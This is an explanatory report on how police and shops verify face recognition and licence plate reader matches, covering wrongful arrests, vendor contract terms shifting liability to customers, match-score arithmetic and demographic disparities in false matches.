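# Human verification of automated face and licence plate matches, and who is liable when it fails

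## What the software reports and what a person is asked to check

Police forces use software that matches faces and licence plates against lists of wanted people and vehicles, and some shops also use face matching. The software makes errors, and the companies that sell it say a human must verify each result before anyone acts on it. Human verification includes any check a person makes between the software's result and action against someone. How well these checks work affects how many people police stop or jail by mistake. Requiring them also affects who is held liable for a mistake, because the last person to approve a wrong match is usually the easiest to blame.

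Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face search returned him as a match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he had not been at the bank. He is now suing the detective, who allegedly relied on the match alone even though department policy treated matches only as leads, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

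In February 2026, a camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's plate, and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) opens with this incident. According to Carscoops, an officer at the scene did not notice in time that the SUV's plate differed from the one the camera reported, and police cleared up the mistake only after handcuffing both adults.

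A careful look at the plate would have shown whether the match was correct in Sherwood, but a careful look at the photographs might not have done so in Florence, because two people can look very much alike.

### From a photograph to a candidate list

A one-to-many face search compares one face image with every face in a database to find the most similar ones. The image of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera, is called the probe image, and the database of known faces is called the gallery. A gallery may hold a police force's custody photographs or, in some of the commercial services that the GAO (the US Congress's auditor) has reviewed, billions of pictures.

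The software finds the face in the probe image and turns it into a long list of numbers that describes the face, as it has already done for every photograph in the gallery. It then scores each gallery photograph for similarity to the probe image and sorts the photographs by score. The top few, or few dozen, photographs are the candidate list. In the FBI's national system, for example, an authorised officer submits a probe image and gets back a ranked list of photographs, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up*.

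That procedure does not establish that the person in the probe image is in the gallery. If the person is absent, the software can still rank the people in the gallery who look most similar, and one of them will be ranked first. Agencies can set a match threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. This removes weaker candidates, including some correct ones, but it does not remove a strong lookalike, and larger galleries contain more strong lookalikes. A false match is a result that links an image to the wrong person or vehicle.

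The score is also easy to misunderstand. A score of 0.95 on a vendor's scale does not mean a 95 per cent chance that the two images show the same person, because the calculation ignores everything else about the case, such as whether the candidate was in the same state on the day. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), from the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, recommends a minimum threshold and training in how to interpret scores. It also advises agencies to think carefully about whether to show reviewers the scores at all, because of the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

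A phone that unlocks with a face makes a one-to-one comparison with a known image. Software that searches a gallery repeats the comparison for every image in it, so an error rate that is harmless on a phone can produce many false matches.

Some police forces and shops also run live searches, in which the software compares each face that passes a camera with everyone in the gallery, here called a watchlist. When a score exceeds the match threshold, the software sends the operator an alert. The operator has until the person walks out of view to check the match, whereas a detective with a candidate list may have weeks.

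### From a plate to an alert

An automated licence plate reader (ALPR) is a camera with software that photographs passing vehicles and reads the characters on their plates. The software compares each plate with a hot list, which is a list of plates that police want to be told about, such as those of stolen cars. If the same characters appear on the list, the software sends an alert to a dispatcher or directly to an officer's phone.

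Software can misread a plate by taking an O for a zero or a 7 for a 2, or by getting the issuing state wrong or ignoring it. In Aurora, Colorado, police stopped a family's blue SUV because its plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The police chief told 9News that the city's plate readers "just read the numbers" and did not recognise the state.

The software can also read a plate correctly but match it to a hot list entry that is wrong. Some entries are stale, meaning out of date, such as one for a stolen car already returned to its owner. Others are wrong from the day they are entered. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded a car reviewer because someone in California had entered a stolen plate in the national crime database with some characters missing, as FOX 9 reported in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*.

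### Four checks under one name

Police and vendors call a match an investigative lead, a label meaning that it does not by itself justify an arrest. The Orlando police policy quoted in Right on Crime's *When Technology Gets It Wrong* is typical: officers must act on the agency's own determination of identity and not solely on the search. The label tells an officer that something more is necessary. It doesn't tell him what, and in practice "human verification" can refer to any of four things:

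1. comparing the two images or the two plates;
2. confirming that the record behind the match is still current;
3. finding corroboration, which is evidence of identity that does not depend on the match, such as phone location or a confirmed alibi;
4. getting approval from a supervisor, a prosecutor or a judge.

In image comparison, the check most people picture, an analyst or the detective looks at the probe image beside the candidates from a face search. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed US standard, divides this work into three levels. Assessment is a quick look, often in real time and often unrecorded. Review is more rigorous and is the usual level for investigative leads, though according to the guide its rigour varies a great deal. Examination is the most rigorous and is for evidence in court. At every level, the guide recommends comparing faces feature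 by feature (ears, nose, scars) instead of relying on an overall impression.

OSAC also uses "verification" much more narrowly than vendors do, to mean that a second examiner reviews the first examiner's opinion or repeats the analysis. This rarely happens in assessment, may happen in review and should happen in examination. If one detective glances at two photographs, that counts as human verification in the broader sense but not in OSAC's.

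The detective may not have any training either. *Feds need rules for using facial recognition tech* (Axios, 2023) reports GAO findings that six US federal agencies ran about 60,000 face searches without proper training requirements in place. What the reviewer has to look at also matters. In a British case, officers accepted a match between Alvi Choudhury and a wanted man, and Choudhury spent almost ten hours in custody. His solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026) that the officers who came to interview Choudhury quickly agreed he was not the man in the picture. Gould represents one side, but if his account is right, anyone who looked for the differences could have seen them. The interviewing officers did, however, have the advantage of seeing Choudhury in person, after he had already been arrested.

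Comparing plates is simpler than comparing faces, since a plate has a correct reading that anyone with a clear view can check. The Roseville Police Department in California has published its procedure. A dispatcher compares the captured image with the hot-list entry. If they match, officers look for the vehicle, read the physical plate themselves and repeat the number to the dispatcher. The procedure sets no minimum time for these checks, which may take place at night while the car is moving.

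Confirming the record falls mostly to dispatchers. In Roseville, the dispatcher asks the agency that made the entry whether it still wants the vehicle. This catches stale records, which checking the plate can't reveal. It is weaker against an entry like the one in Plymouth, because the other agency may well answer from the same faulty record. It also only helps if the officer accepts the answer. In Gunnison, Colorado, in September 2026, dispatch twice told an officer that a car was not stolen and he stopped it at gunpoint anyway, according to Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026). Live watchlists also need this step, but searches of old custody photographs have no real equivalent, because being in such a gallery doesn't mean that anybody is looking for you.

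Detectives are responsible for corroborating a match, and they usually have time to do so when the crime has already been committed. They can check where the candidate's phone was or whether an employer's records place him somewhere else. This is the best check against a strong lookalike because it does not depend on appearance. Police sometimes use a photo line-up instead, in which a witness picks the suspect from several faces. This is poor corroboration because the software selected the candidate for his resemblance to the culprit, and the witness is apt to choose him for the same reason. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* attributes the wrongful arrests of at least seven people to such line-ups.

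An officer following a car has much less information to check, little more than the vehicle's make, colour and type. In Aurora, though, those would have been enough to tell an SUV from a motorcycle. Even a correct plate and a current record identify only the car, not the driver.

Approval is the last step, and the person who gives it often knows the least. Before issuing an arrest warrant, a US judge decides whether the detective's sworn statement shows probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. That statement may be the only information the judge has. In an Indiana case described by the ACLU of Minnesota, police got a warrant after the detective swore to having "utilized the Clearview AI software to positively identify the female suspect" (Clearview sells face searches). The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains that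 a face search alone does not give police a positive identification. A judge who doesn't know this has little reason to ask what other evidence the detective has. In most plate stops, the officer decides alone within minutes, without going to a judge first.

### The chain from vendor to judge

At least five parties are involved in a match. The vendor makes the software and writes the terms of use. The agency (the police force or shop that buys the software) chooses the settings and sets policy. An operator runs the search or receives the alert. An arresting officer acts on the match, and a judge may approve the arrest beforehand or rule on it afterwards. In a small department, the operator and the arresting officer can be the same person. A plate match also involves whoever entered the record, possibly in another state.

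The match in Kimberlee Williams's case passed through more people than most. A corporate investigator gave a detective in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, a lead from a face search. The detective sought her arrest, and officers in Oklahoma arrested her on a Maryland warrant. She then spent months in jail, although she had never been to Maryland before her arrest, according to the ACLU (2026), the civil liberties organisation that represents her. Its lawyers say that the only follow-up to the search was a visual comparison. Officers serving a warrant from another state are not able to reopen the identification, and can reasonably assume that someone has already checked it. Several people can therefore handle a match that only one of them has checked.

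### Two views of the check

Flock Safety, the leading US vendor of plate readers, takes the view that human verification catches errors when people do it properly. After the Plymouth stop, it told FOX 9 that officers should independently verify the plate, the vehicle details and the circumstances before they act. Detroit's police chief made a similar argument after his officers wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reported that he said the software had done what it was designed to do, and that the department attributed the problem to its handling of the line-up.

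The other view is that the requirement mainly assigns blame. Madeleine Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A rule that a human must verify every match may also work as a liability shield for the vendor, leaving operators, officers and cities legally responsible for errors.

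Counts of errors that people caught in time would support the first view, and the best ones come from Roseville. Of 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles, 1,011 were misreads, and the Roseville Police Department reports that none of these led to a stop or an arrest. The result is strong, but the department is reporting on itself, and the figure covers only misreads, so it doesn't show how often officers stopped a car over a stale record. The count also gives some support to the other view, because staff had to discard about five misreads for every two correct reads. The vendor's errors created that work, and the city paid for it.

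The results look worse in Oak Park, Illinois. The Institute for Justice found that in a typical reporting period, at least a third of the stops that followed a Flock alert ended with police releasing the driver because of data problems. The institute is suing two cities over their cameras and is not neutral, but it took these figures from the village's own oversight reports.

The claim that a check works when done "properly" cannot be tested if every wrongful arrest counts as proof that someone did the check badly. The fair test is to set the steps in advance, as Roseville has done, and then count how many errors get past people who follow them. Experiments in which trained reviewers compare faces under realistic conditions can also help.

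Supporting the blame view requires cases where the person checking lacked the time, training or information to catch the error, together with contracts and court rulings that leave the vendor paying little or nothing. Showing that officers get the blame isn't enough, because an officer who ignores his own department's policy may deserve it. The case would be stronger if vendors could have prevented the same errors more cheaply by changing the software.

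Both views could be right. A check might stop nine errors in ten and still leave an officer responsible for the one he had no realistic chance of noticing. The share of errors that checks catch is hard to measure because failures end up in court and in the news, while a detective who rejects a candidate list usually leaves no public record. The Institute for Justice could find only one jurisdiction, Oak Park, that regularly publishes its plate reader errors.

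## What vendors promise, disclaim and require of users

In August 2026 the city of North Port, Florida, gave notice that it intended to renew its police department's subscription to Clearview AI without inviting other bids. The City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026) comes with a 39-page packet that includes Clearview's sales claims and its legal terms. The subscription costs $11,400 in the first year, after a 60 per cent discount, and $28,500 in the second.

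### The accuracy claim

To justify skipping competitive bidding, Clearview's chief legal officer signed a notarised statement that no other company offers the same combination of features. He writes that Clearview's algorithm "has consistently achieved greater than 99% accuracy across all demographics" in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. Two pages later, in the terms of service, Clearview "makes no guarantees as to the accuracy of its search and identification software".

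Both statements can be true, because a footnote greatly narrows the first. Its demographic claim refers to one-to-one comparisons of visa, border and custody photographs, whereas North Port's detectives would run one-to-many searches of more than 50 billion images. The claim goes back to 2021, when Clearview AI announced one-to-one scores of 99.42 to 99.81 per cent on four kinds of official photograph, and over 99 per cent for every demographic group. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*, the chief executive at the time said the company entered the one-to-one test because NIST had at first required it and because no other NIST test broke the results down by race.

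The footnote also covers one-to-many searches that NIST tested in June 2024, again using custody, webcam, visa and border photographs. These tests measure how often the software ranks the right person first when he is in the gallery, but not what it returns when he isn't. None of the listed categories resembles a still from a shop's ceiling camera. Accuracy is much lower on surveillance images and harder to measure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The 99 per cent figure is a real test result, but it doesn't measure the chance that a search in North Port will find the right man.

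Clearview used to claim more on weaker evidence. In March 2020 its lawyer, Tor Ekeland (2020), told Senator Edward Markey that the software had scored 100 per cent in a company test on 834 federal and state legislators. Politicians have plenty of pictures online, so the test could not show what happens when the gallery has no picture of the person. NIST's tests are much better evidence. Clearview has also become more careful in its terms of service. In the April 2024 version, Clearview AI told customers that NIST had found its algorithm "highly accurate", but in the 2026 version it only links to the results.

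### The duty to verify

Clearview AI described its results as "indicative and not definitive" in its *Code of Conduct* of October 2020, and it still calls them indicative in the March 2026 terms that North Port received. Under those terms, the customer accepts every result "solely as an investigative lead" and must verify it "through additional research and investigation" before relying on it for any legal purpose.

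Of the four checks called human verification, corroboration fits Clearview's wording best, because even a close comparison of two photographs is not additional research. But the terms of service don't specify how much research is enough or whether anyone must record it. A detective who learns that the candidate lives in the right town could say he has complied.

The 2024 version came with one definite step. Clearview AI required more than one person in the agency to review any search result used as a lead. This is closer to what OSAC means by verification, although the second person did not have to repeat the comparison. (The surviving copy is one that Cochise County, Arizona, had edited, so some of its wording may be the county's.)

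In both 2020 and 2024, Clearview also barred users from putting search results in evidence or in any court filing. This should stop a detective from presenting a match as proof, as one did in the Indiana warrant case. But a detective who follows the rule might also leave the search out of his sworn statement, and the judge would then have no reason to ask how the detective got the suspect's name.

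In 2024 Clearview warned customers that results might mix pictures of the right person with pictures of "other similar-looking individuals". The 2026 version weakens the warning by replacing that phrase with "incidental data pertaining to other individuals". An officer who reads it would not learn that the wrong people in his results are likely to look like the right one, which is the main thing he needs to know when he checks them.

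Vendors pass the duty to verify matches to their customers, who then write it into their own rules and so pass it to whoever runs the search. The Department of the Interior (2026), whose Bureau of Indian Affairs uses Clearview to look for missing persons, crime victims and suspects, treats every output as a lead that someone must independently review and verify.

### Who pays for a wrongful arrest

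Suppose a North Port detective runs a still from a shop camera through Clearview and arrests the man at the top of the candidate list, who is innocent. The man sues the city, and the city asks Clearview to pay a share.

The warranty clause won't help the city, because Clearview doesn't promise that its product will work as described. It provides the service "as is", disclaims the accuracy and reliability of the results, and tells customers that they use them at their own risk. A company that supplied face matching to the Rite Aid pharmacy chain also disclaimed accuracy.

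Clearview makes no promise about accuracy that the city could enforce, so it has a defence even if the detective verified the match, as the agreement requires, and was fooled by a strong resemblance. If he didn't verify it, he broke the agreement, and Clearview has a second defence because it accepts no liability for claims that arise from a user's breach.

Clearview offers its customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their damages and legal costs. It applies to lawsuits that arise from Clearview's gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and to claims that its training data infringed intellectual property. It usually wouldn't cover an ordinary false match, because a search that returns a lookalike has worked as designed.

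Clearview also limits its total liability under the agreement to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, or about $11,400 during North Port's first year. The cap applies even to gross negligence, and the clause makes no exception for the indemnity. On a literal reading, the city could prove gross negligence and still recover only a year's subscription. A court might reject that reading because it would leave the indemnity worth very little, and courts do not always enforce such clauses as written. The clauses also don't bind the arrested man, who never signed them.

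Clearview's 2024 terms required a city to indemnify the company, where state law allowed it, against a range of claims that included lawsuits over unauthorised use. The city also had to supply or pay for a lawyer if a third party subpoenaed Clearview about the city's searches. The 2026 terms omit the sentence requiring the indemnity, and customers now only have to cooperate over subpoenas that don't concern wrongdoing by Clearview. A city that signs today still gives up most of its chance of recovering money from the company.

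### Plate reader agreements

Flock Safety divides responsibility in much the same way. Under its December 2025 agreement with the police in Bellevue, Kentucky, the customer is responsible for "all acts and omissions" of its users. In its *Services Agreement Order Form* (2025) for Fort Bend County, Texas, the company tells the buyer at the outset that the attached terms include warranty disclaimers and liability limits.

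In an undated memorandum with the Tulsa Police Department, Flock limits its liability for direct damages to $100 or the fees paid under the memorandum, whichever is greater. Flock Safety's *Customer Data Sharing Authorization*, a form for agencies that want to share data, sets the same limit. An agency that pays no fees under either document could recover at most $100 in direct damages, even if Flock had been negligent.

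Los Angeles borrowed 50 Flock cameras after the Palisades fire of January 2025. The memorandum for the loan names the city and its users as responsible for all acts and omissions, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). It has no provision for data breaches or any other liability that Flock causes. The police chief signed it but did not date it, and the city attorney's signature line is blank. If a misread led to a lawsuit, the city might still have claims against Flock under the general law, because the memorandum omits Flock's liability rather than disclaiming it.

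The department also has contracts with two other plate reader vendors, Motorola and Axon. The Motorola contract bars the company from giving plate data to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and allows the department to audit the company's privacy and security programme once a year. The Axon contract makes the department the sole owner of its data. A large customer can evidently get specific promises from a vendor when it wants them, but the ones the inspector general describes all concern data. So do the terms the office recommends for future contracts (security, privacy, access, retention and auditing). The inspector general warns that stops based on outdated records could create "substantial legal and financial liability concerns", but doesn't recommend asking vendors to share that liability.

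Flock's public arguments over its standard terms have also concerned data. In February, Flock Safety said in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026) that it had removed a sentence promising not to sell customer data because the sentence was redundant. Jay Stanley of the ACLU counted this among at least four changes in seven months and advised cities to consult a lawyer before signing or renewing. By August, Flock had restored the promise. In *Building on Trust*, its chief legal officer, Dan Haley (2026), also announced that sharing customer data without permission would count on its face as a breach of contract, with all the usual remedies.

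Haley also lists new duties for customers. They must confirm that they have the rights and permissions to supply their data, and they must obtain any signs, notices or consents that their cameras require. Flock may now suspend a customer it reasonably suspects of misuse, without first establishing a violation. These changes don't affect contracts that customers negotiated separately. Haley does not mention misreads or the accuracy of alerts. Flock evidently revises its terms when enough people object, so it may make no promise about accuracy partly because customers have seldom pressed for one.

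### The case for the vendors

A vendor can't see the investigation behind a search. Clearview, for example, receives a photograph and returns links to web pages, without knowing whether the suspect has an alibi, what the witnesses saw or whether the detective has already ruled somebody out. To check an arrest, the company would have to read the case file, and few people would want a private firm with billions of photographs to have case files too. Ekeland told Markey that a small start-up "cannot effectively act" as an oversight body for the country's police. Clearview instead asked each customer to appoint an administrator to monitor that customer's searches.

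A search tool is also supposed to return possibilities. If Clearview showed only near-certain matches, it would miss people a detective could identify with a little more work, including missing children and victims of abuse. Extra candidates do little harm as long as somebody checks them before acting. In a June 2020 letter to a House committee, Ekeland (2020) pointed out that the software did not name anyone, and that the investigator identified the people in the pictures by following the links.

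The police can prevent wrongful arrests more easily than vendors can. Only the police can arrest people, the law already requires them to have good grounds, and a detective can find out where a suspect was with a phone call or a records request. A vendor that had to pay for every wrongful arrest would raise its prices to cover them, and $11,400 a year doesn't buy much insurance. Small departments might then lose a tool that helps solve serious crimes, because of mistakes other departments made. Clear warnings also help, since a vendor that sold its matches as proof of identity would do more damage than one that told every user not to rely on them.

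This argument is mostly right about corroboration. The detective is far better placed than Clearview to check an alibi, and if he doesn't, it is hard to see why Clearview should pay. The argument is weaker when the error is difficult to spot. In the same 2020 letter, Ekeland wrote that matches between two faces are "easily checked for accuracy with the naked eye". If that were so, Clearview would have little need to demand additional research. And although a vendor can't see the investigation, it knows far more than any customer about when its software's results are likely to be wrong.

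### What stays in the vendor's hands

Agencies choose many of their own settings, but only from the options the vendor has built, and a busy department may well keep the defaults. At least six of the vendor's design choices affect how easily a person can catch an error.

1. The match threshold is the agency's to set only if the vendor allows it. The Department of Justice advises agencies to override their minimum only in emergencies. In 2019 Clearview fixed the threshold and gave users no way to change it.

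2. The length of the candidate list determines how many lookalikes the reviewer sees. When Ekeland demonstrated the app to Congress with a Rembrandt self-portrait, it returned 325 pictures to scroll through. A long list is tiring to check, while a list of one invites the reviewer to treat the result as an answer.

3. The vendor decides whether scores appear on the screen at all, and in what form. A number such as 0.95 can make a weak candidate look certain to someone who takes it for a probability.

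4. Image-quality limits could stop a bad search before it starts. Clearview warns in its terms that a poor probe image can make results less accurate. The software could refuse such an image or attach the warning to the results, where the detective would see it. Clearview also has a feature called Enhance that brightens, sharpens, crops or flips the probe image, and the company keeps a record of the edits. Someone who reviews the match later would want to see the original picture too.

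5. Logging determines whether anyone can find out afterwards how well the check worked. In Los Angeles, officers can record what they did about an alert in Axon's software, but only by picking a single option from a list. If they pick nothing, the software enters "no action taken". The inspector general found that entry for 4,575 of the 5,911 different plates that set off alerts in two months, and could not tell from it which officers had made a decision and which had skipped the question. The roof-mounted cameras, which Motorola supplies, don't record outcomes at all.

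6. Alert rules determine what triggers an alert and what the officer sees first. An alert in a Los Angeles police car doesn't immediately show why the plate is on the hot list, so the officer has to look that up separately, perhaps while following the car. The vendor can also decide whether an entry with missing characters should set off an alert at all, as one did in Plymouth.

Several of these choices would let a vendor enforce its own conditions. Clearview gives every user a separate login and keeps a history of searches, so it could have enforced its 2024 rule about a second reviewer by locking each result until a colleague had signed in and looked at it. That wouldn't have guaranteed a careful look, but it would have recorded who took part, and Clearview wouldn't have needed to see any of the investigation.

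Vendors can also change the software during a contract. Flock's agreement with Bellevue allows it to make any update it considers necessary or useful, on the understanding that updates will not reduce the quality of the service. Clearview may add or remove features and normally must give notice only if the change materially harms the customer's use. A few months after a department tests how well its officers catch errors, they may be checking the output of a different system.

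## Why face searches return convincing wrong answers

When the culprit isn't in the gallery, the reviewer has to reject a candidate the software chose because he looks like the culprit. How often this happens depends mainly on who is in the gallery and how high the agency sets the match threshold.

### From a photograph to a score

The software first finds the face in the picture, then turns and resizes it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. Errors can start at this stage. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind the UK's Police National Database, mentions searches in which a small face in the background caused a false match.

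A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, called a vector. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) tested open-source systems in which the network converts an image 112 pixels square into 512 numbers. None of these numbers represents a simple feature such as the width of the nose. Developers train the network on many labelled photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people don't.

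To compare two faces, these systems measure the angle between their vectors, using a formula called cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if they are nearly at right angles. Two pictures of one person usually score higher than pictures of two people, but the ranges overlap, so an old or blurred picture of the culprit can score lower than a sharp picture of a stranger who resembles him.

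NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the results of a search depend on its settings. Police searches have traditionally returned a fixed number of candidates, whatever their scores. A search with a match threshold can return no candidates.

Without a threshold, every search for someone who isn't in the gallery produces false matches. NIST therefore puts the false positive rate of such searches at 100 per cent and adds that a human investigation "is needed to exonerate such candidates".

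### Why 93 per cent is not a probability

Face recognition software gave Robert Dillon a match score of 93 per cent before he was wrongfully arrested. Each vendor chooses its own scale, so the meaning of such a score depends on the vendor. According to NIST, some vendors score from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a given score often changes between software versions.

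Some vendors also adjust each score based on the other scores in the same search, which can make the top candidate look more convincing even though the photographs have not changed. In an illustration from NIST, the adjustment raises the top candidate's score from 9.81 to 10 and lowers the runner-up's from 6.63 to 5.03.

Even on a fixed scale, the chance that a match is right depends on how likely the culprit was to be in the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 for people who were not. The table shows how the results changed with the threshold.

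| Match threshold | Person in gallery: found | Person not in gallery: a wrong face returned | The same, for Black women | The same, for white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

Suppose a police force sets the threshold at 0.80. If the culprit is in the gallery in half of its searches, about 97 per cent of the searches that return a face will find the right person. If he is there in only one search in 20, the figure falls to about 66 per cent. The detective sees the same kind of score in both cases and usually can't tell which case he is in because, as Bhatta and colleagues point out, police typically don't know whether the person they are looking for has a photograph in the gallery.

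### The gallery arithmetic

The number of false matches grows in proportion to the size of the gallery. If the software compares a probe image with N faces, and each wrong face has a small chance f of passing the threshold, about N × f wrong faces will pass. With 10 million faces and a false match rate of one in a million, about ten wrong faces will pass in each search.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that at least one wrong face passes as 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of photographs searched. In this example, the chance is more than 99.99 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent would require a false match rate of about one in a billion. Galleries of this size are not unusual. The search that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Michigan covered 49 million photographs.

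The same arithmetic suggests that the error rate in the British test would be much higher in a full police database. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. That is about 100 times as many as the test gallery. At a threshold of 0.85, the test produced a wrong face in only 0.2 per cent of searches for people who were not in the gallery. If the software follows the formula and the mix of people is the same, the rate in the full database would be about 20 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the test gallery had equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people, and the database probably does not.

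Most one-to-many algorithms follow the formula, according to NIST, but a significant minority work differently, and some of those keep the false positive rate steady as the gallery grows. This improvement doesn't help an agency that searches without a threshold, because the closest lookalike among 10 million people will generally resemble the person in the search photo more than the closest among 10,000.

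### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. A police force runs 1,000 searches, and the culprit is in the gallery in 500 of them. The software finds him in 90 per cent of those, or 450. In the other 550 searches, he is absent or missed, and the software returns a wrong face 30 per cent of the time, or 165 times. In total, it returns 615 faces, of which 450, or about 73 per cent, are right.

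A reviewer then compares each face with the probe image and accepts 90 per cent of the true matches. The share of accepted matches that are correct also depends on how many wrong ones the reviewer accepts.

| | Right faces | Wrong faces | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the software | 450 | 165 | 27% |
| Accepted by a reviewer who passes 10% of wrong faces | 405 | 16.5 | 4% |
| Accepted by a reviewer who passes 40% of wrong faces | 405 | 66 | 14% |

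A reviewer might accept only 10 per cent of wrong faces if they belonged to random strangers, but may accept about 40 per cent of those a face search returns, because the software selects lookalikes. Review would still halve the share of wrong faces. However, a force that tests its reviewers on easy pairs will expect 4 per cent of accepted matches to be wrong, when the true figure would be 14 per cent.

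The 30 per cent figure is towards the high end of the range of real results. The National Physical Laboratory found a similar figure at a threshold of 0.70 when it weighted each group of people equally, but 13 per cent when it reweighted its searches to match the people police arrest. The assumption that the culprit is in the gallery half the time matters at least as much as the 30 per cent figure. If he is there in only a fifth of searches, 38 per cent of the matches that the more lenient reviewer accepts will be wrong.

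### The same faces fool people and software

The reviewer's mistakes are related to the software's. A second reviewer who also passed 40 per cent of wrong faces would cut the share of wrong matches from 14 per cent to about 7 per cent if their mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's, but would remove none if both reviewers fell for the same lookalikes.

Software and the people who check its results are likely to confuse the same faces. In a 2023 article for NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, Clare Garvie notes that many algorithms give higher scores to wrong people who share the culprit's race, sex and age. People tend to confuse such faces too, so she concludes that the reviewer may compound the software's errors instead of correcting them.

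*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 104 students. Each student learned a face by sorting photographs of it from photographs of other people, then looked for it in a line-up of six. In most of the line-ups, the researchers had replaced that person with the closest lookalike that software could find in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images.

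The lookalikes from the largest gallery had an average similarity score of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for those from the smallest. The students chose the lookalike in 20 per cent of line-ups with the largest gallery and 8 per cent with the smallest, so the extra resemblance that the software measured was evidently visible to people too.

The experiment used only eight target faces, all of them Black men, and the largest gallery came from a later version of the photograph collection than the other two. The students worked from memory, as witnesses do, while police reviewers can compare the two pictures side by side. The students' error rates therefore don't apply to police reviewers. Police galleries, however, can be a thousand times larger than the largest one in the experiment.

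### What NIST's tests show

The best software is now very good at finding people from good photographs. In April 2025, Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported that the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07 per cent on custody photographs in a gallery of 12 million people. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all of NIST's custody-photograph tests and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40 per cent since the year before.

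NIST publishes a report card for each algorithm, and Clearview's shows how much the error rate depends on the type of picture. NIST tested the company's June 2024 algorithm on a gallery of 1.6 million people. With no minimum similarity score, the algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.08 per cent of searches with a frontal custody photograph. The figure was 0.74 per cent with a webcam picture, 4.4 per cent with a profile view and 4.9 per cent with a picture from an immigration kiosk. The best algorithm in each test made fewer errors than Clearview's, but even the best error rates were far higher for the harder pictures.

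A strict threshold raises these figures. When NIST set it so that only 0.3 per cent of searches for people not in the database returned anyone, Clearview's algorithm missed the right person in 12.9 per cent of searches with a profile view. A department that wants very few false matches will sometimes miss the culprit, and will do so more often when the picture is poor.

### Who gets falsely matched

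False matches are more common for some ethnic groups than others. In the British test at a threshold of 0.80, searches for people who were not in the database returned a wrong face 0.04 per cent of the time for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent, but the exact figure is uncertain because the test included only 60 of them.

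NIST finds that most leading algorithms produce more false positives for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young. The size of the gap depends on the vendor. One algorithm produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women, while another had no group with more than three times the rate for East European women. The gallery contained over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, but that explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap.

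These differences matter even when the rates for a single comparison are low, because searching a large gallery involves many comparisons. For one algorithm at a fixed threshold, NIST measured a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. At the second rate, a search for a Nigerian woman over 65 would produce about 14 false matches in a gallery containing a thousand other Nigerian women of that age.

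A wrong match puts the person in the gallery at risk, and that person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the unknown person in the probe image. Each group's risk therefore depends partly on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top wrong candidate, at a threshold of 0.70, if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women make up about 1 per cent of the arrests it counted but would be 9 per cent of the wrong candidates, while white men make up 69 per cent of the arrests and would be 29 per cent of the wrong candidates.

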